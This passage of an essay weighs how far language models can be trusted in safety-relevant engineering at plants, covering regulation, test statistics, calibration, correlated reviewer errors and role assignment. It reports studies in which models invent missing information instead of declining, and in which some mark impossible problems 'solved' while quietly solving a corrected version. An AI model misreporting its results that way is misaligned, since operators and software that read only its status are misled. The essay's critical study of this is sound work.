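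The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, which Sinha Roy and colleagues recommend as a guide for nuclear regulators. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of safety assurance and does not give manufacturers a way to certify a general-purpose language model.

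Cybersecurity agencies have been more explicit about language models. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued voluntary joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance covers language models, agents and other machine learning. The agencies advise against relying on language models for safety decisions, and they call for human oversight, testing before deployment and a safe way to continue if the AI fails.

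### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its requirements depend on a system's intended purpose. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component in the management or operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A tool that monitors equipment to protect people or the plant could meet this definition, but one that uses the same language model only to search manuals probably would not.

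The provider of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The instructions must state the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The training and test data must suit the setting where the system will be used. These duties come close to requiring the provider to state where the system stops being reliable, but they do not require testing under every off-nominal condition.

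The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, including publishing summaries of training content. Meeting those duties does not qualify a model for use in a power station. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a safety component can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of that role. It would then need evidence of how the system performs in its own plant, which the model's developer is unlikely to have.

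Under the original Act, the duties for these high-risk uses were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A plant owner should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the version adopted in 2024.

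## Checks and evidence needed for a safety-relevant role

The EU's AI Act does not specify how many tests would demonstrate appropriate accuracy. Statistical methods can give a number, but only under conditions that rarely hold when a plant is in trouble.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on any one case with probability q, independently of the other cases. It then passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

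(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-defence program many times. Forty-eight versions passed all 200 acceptance tests, which put the upper limit on each version's failure rate at 1.5%, with 95% confidence. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 tests.

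The limit holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the term *operational profile* from software engineering for the demands placed on a system in use and how often each occurs. Two plants with the same model can have different failure rates because the model receives different questions at each. A benchmark of deliberately hard questions helps find faults, but its score does not measure the failure rate at either plant.

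In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for describing systems. At first, 309 of 604 attempts passed an automatic check, and all 604 passed after the models revised them using the checker's feedback. For descriptions like those tested, this puts the rate of failing the check below about 0.5% for the whole procedure, including the checker's feedback. That rate does not count translations that pass the check but describe the wrong system.

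The trials must also be independent and correctly marked. If a tester rewords 3,000 problems ten times each, the 30,000 trials may give little more information than 3,000 would. If the marker misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### Rare conditions and changed models

An average failure rate can hide a condition in which the model always fails. If such a condition makes up 1 in 100,000 cases in ordinary use, a sample of 30,000 cases will miss it 74% of the time. The claim that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases would be true, but of no use to an operator facing that condition. A model that operators consult only during faults needs to be tested on 30,000 faults, which is more than any plant has.

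Testers can simulate rare faults much more often than they occur in practice and then weight the results by the faults' real frequencies. Zhao describes this method, called *importance sampling*. It requires knowing the real frequencies, and it cannot cover faults that the simulator leaves out.

Another method estimates how likely the next case is to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 trials revealed five kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 0.5%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. Their basic guarantee again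 requires test cases drawn from actual use. An extension allows for a different mix of cases if the tester knows how that mix differs from actual use, but the owner of a plant with an unnoticed fault does not know this.

A change in the model can also invalidate its earlier test results. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems made impossible by one altered value or assumption, and counted how many they rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 out of 30 in three runs. In a new round about a day later, with the same prompts, model identifier and software, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary more than the first three runs showed. Either way, an owner relying on the earlier scores would have expected the model in use to reject more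 of these problems than it did.

An owner can reduce this risk by running a model with published weights on local computers, which Jeon and colleagues' system for structural reliability allows. The model then stays fixed until the owner replaces it, and the replacement needs its own tests.

### Whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar case

Testing would matter less if a model reliably warned when a case was outside its competence. Researchers can study this by asking models how confident they are. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

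The best test on new problems comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. Its estimates averaged 62% on the 87 conjectures that were well defined and still open, but it settled nine (10%). It often mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a nearly complete proof.

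The estimates were more useful as a ranking. Sol settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The size of the difference in success rates is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. An engineer could still use such estimates to decide which of a model's analyses to examine first, but could not use them as probabilities in a fault tree.

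Calibration also varies between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in a question-answering test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material.

In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best two of 15 models were about as well calibrated as the one person who took the test, while five did worse than someone who guessed at random and reported that they were guessing. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The better models generally gave these 25% confidence, which is correct for a guess among four options, so they can recognise an obvious gap in their knowledge.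 A gap is harder to recognise when a plant has been modified, because the plant may look just like a familiar one.

### Effects of reasoning training

Training a model to reason step by step generally seems to make its stated confidence more reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But a long chain of reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and accuracy on logic problems grew from 34 to 47 percentage points after it had worked through them.

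The results for declining to answer are less favourable. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), reasoning training made models 24% less likely on average to decline unanswerable questions. The models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning, invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer. Those models are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These models typically identified what information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

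Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several of the smaller models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. On average, the models became 14.7% better at declining, and they kept their ability to answer normal questions. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding only final answers, which developers can change, rather than from reasoning itself.

Yang and Wang's mechanics problems test this ability in engineering. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading there of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 cases, they pointed out the contradiction and solved a corrected problem, but still reported the original as "solved". An engineer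 who read the whole reply would see the correction, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the accompanying prose.

The answer format made a large difference. When Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of the 30 flawed problems to rejecting all of them. But other models then solved fewer valid problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved 25 of 30, down from 29. An owner who changes the answer format to catch more flaws should therefore also retest the model on valid problems.

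All these flaws contradict something else in the problem. But a description that leaves out a leaking valve can be consistent, and then it contains nothing for a model to reject. A model's failure to object is therefore not evidence that a case is familiar. A conventional program can at least compare the plant's recorded conditions with the range in which the owner has tested the model, but it will also miss a change that no instrument records.

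### Physical checks, solvers and plant data

Conservation laws are the easiest check on an engineering answer. Mass and energy that enter a cooling circuit must leave it or accumulate there, so a result that breaks this balance is wrong. Limiting cases can reveal missing mechanisms. As a column gets shorter and its slenderness approaches zero, Euler's formula gives a stress that grows without limit, which no material can bear. An engineer who takes the formula to that limit discovers that it omits yielding, without having to know this in advance.

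A wrong model can pass both checks. In the earlier cooling example, with 4,200 kW of heat and 50 kg/s of water entering at 35 °C, mass and energy balance exactly whether or not some of the water leaks around the machine.

A second solver catches mistakes in programming and numerical method. Yang and Wang used two independent methods for every problem and required them to agree to one part in a million. Both methods solved the same equations, so their agreement could not reveal a wrong equation. Yang and Wang also used OpenSees for three of the five main families of problems. In one of these, OpenSees represented the bending differently, and they accepted differences of up to 3%. Such looser agreement can be stronger evidence than exact agreement between solvers that make the same assumptions. But as with the building frames, comparing two solvers does not check a description that they share.

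Plant data can expose a wrong description, but only if the instrument is in the right place. In the leaking circuit, the temperature downstream of the junction where the two streams rejoin does not depend on the size of the leak. Readings there would match the wrong model at every heat load and total flow, so even years of records would add no evidence about the leak. A single reading between the machine and the junction would reveal the leak. Before trusting a match with plant data, an engineer should ask what the instrument would have shown if the model were wrong.

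### A second language model

An owner might ask another language model to review the first one's work. Suppose each misses a given error with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of r. The probability that both miss it is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the covariance of their misses. If p is 0.1, 1% of errors get past both reviewers when they are independent, and 5.5% do when r is 0.5. In the second case, the second reviewer catches less than half of the errors the first one missed.

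In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If two reviewers with p = 0.1 had the average correlation, 4.5% of errors would get past both. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the correlation was also high, at 0.44, in a test with more clear-cut answers.

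The gain from adding reviewers soon runs out. If k reviewers have an average correlation of r, their votes carry roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent votes. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models judging the quality of answers were worth about 3.5, and that varying the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

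Language models share errors in fields as different as law and forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

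Buying the second model from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that those from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests choosing models that write differently, and measures similarity by how much better two models' texts compress together than separately. The most different pairs of models had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

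None of these studies measured r for hazard analysis. Ron and colleagues' programs are the closest case, and they failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that covers three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. The votes mostly removed faults found in only one program and left the shared ones.

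A second model is more useful if it does a different job from the first. In the finite element study described earlier, a tester that wrote its checks without seeing the program exposed errors that the programmer had missed. A reviewer can also work from different evidence, such as a survey of the plant instead of the drawings.

### Human review

An engineer who reviews a model's work may know things the model doesn't, and can inspect the pump directly. But the same formula applies to a person and a model. Suppose the model and an engineer working alone would each get 10% of analyses wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If the engineer reads the model's answer first and accepts half of its errors, 5% of all analyses go into use with an error.

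It is unclear whether engineers over-rely on models to this extent. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* that continuous use can erode engineers' knowledge and critical thinking, and that engineers may adopt output without verifying it enough, but they do not measure either effect. The danger does seem real, given the experiment in which AI assistance lowered consultants' performance on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The effect could be quite different in size among safety engineers, who review other people's calculations as part of their work.

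A plant can measure what share of errors its own engineers catch by putting known errors into some of the drafts they review. It should correct those drafts before anyone uses them. The errors should include omissions, such as a missing flow path, because a reviewer can check every statement in a draft without noticing what it leaves out. Having the engineer make an independent estimate before opening the draft should also lower the correlation between the engineer's errors and the model's.

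### Assigning roles

Otten and colleagues classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts and how much harm an error could do. The combination gives one of four risk levels, and the higher levels require more validation and oversight. This is a reasonable start, but two uses at the same level can differ greatly in how easily anyone could detect an error. The evidence on checks and unfamiliar systems suggests sorting tasks by these properties:

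- *Consequence* is the harm that would follow if the answer were wrong and nobody noticed in time.
- *Checkability* is the chance that a check with different assumptions would expose the error before anyone acted on it.
- *Novelty* is the distance between the system in its present condition and the cases on which the owner has tested both the model and the checks.

If an error would have minor consequences, ordinary care is enough. If the consequences would be serious but a strong check exists, the model can draft or propose, because safety then depends mainly on the check. Jeon and colleagues' system works this way and also asks the user to confirm or correct the key decisions. If the consequences would be serious and the check is weak, the model should only add to what people have already worked out, so that a bad suggestion wastes time and a missing one leaves them no worse off than without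 the model.

Past test results are weaker evidence in new conditions, both for the model and for the checks. An owner should treat a check as weak in a new condition until someone has shown that it works there.

### A modified cooling system

Suppose that the cooling circuit has no leak, but its owner adds a bypass pipe and valve so that staff can divert water around the machine during maintenance. Water leaving the machine must stay at or below 58 °C. That requires a flow through the machine of

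4,200 / (4.2 × (58 − 35)) ≈ 43.5 kg/s

The bypass can therefore take at most 6.5 kg/s, or 13% of the total. The only outlet thermometer is downstream of where the bypass rejoins the circuit, so it now measures the temperature of the mixture instead of the water leaving the machine, as it did before the change.

| Task | Harm from an unnoticed error | Best independent check | Role for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
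| Finding reports of leaking bypass valves | Low, as engineers still do the analysis | Reading the reports, which does not reveal any that the search missed | Search |
| Writing the heat-balance model | High | A hand calculation, an inspection of the pipes and a test of the circuit | Draft the model for a solver, with an engineer confirming every flow path |
| Listing the hazards of the change | High if one is missing | None that proves the list complete | Add to the team's finished list |
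| Explaining a high temperature during operation | High, with little time | A measurement that separates the possible causes | Suggest causes and measurements |
| Moving the bypass valve | High and immediate | None before the valve moves | None |

Records from before the change could support a heat-balance model of the old circuit, but they contain no bypass flow, so they can't test a model of the new one. The owner should install a thermometer between the machine and the junction, then open the valve until 5 kg/s flows through the bypass. A correct model predicts 57.2 °C at the new thermometer and 55 °C at the old one. If the new thermometer's reading differs from this by more than measurement error, either the description of the plant or an instrument is wrong. After this test, the new thermometer provides a strong check on the flow through the machine, and conventional logic can shut the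 machine down at a fixed temperature whatever the language model advises.

These roles can change. If the valve had a mechanical stop that kept the bypass flow below 6.5 kg/s, a wrong movement could no longer overheat the machine at its normal load and total flow. The owner could then consider letting a model control the valve, after testing the model with the stop in place.

### Comparison with human engineers

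The most serious objection is that human engineers also fail on unfamiliar systems, and nobody asks an engineer for 30,000 clean trials. Ron and colleagues' experiment repeats one from 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a version of the same program. The failures of those versions were also strongly correlated, and many arose in the geometric parts of the program. Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians also spend years on problems they wrongly expect to solve. If a model with good checks misses fewer hazards than the team it assists or replaces, excluding it makes the plant less safe.

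The objection is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but people's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the panel of models, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. A mistaken belief about bypass valves may affect only a few of 50 plants if each relies on a different team, but if all 50 use one model, the same mistake or a bad update can reach every plant at once.

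A fair comparison would give engineers and models the same altered systems, documents, tools and time, and would let both ask for measurements. It would test people alone, the model alone, and people using the model both before and after doing their own analysis. It should include some unaltered systems to count false alarms. Scoring should weight dangerous omissions more heavily than harmless errors, and should record whether each group recognized when a problem was beyond its ability. The comparison should also measure how often the plant's existing checks would have caught each group's errors, because a model that made more errors could still be safer if those errors were easier to catch.

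Such a study would need about 435 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 5% one at the usual significance level. Showing that either group's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a miss, so even a fair comparison could not replace physical safeguards against the rarest failures.
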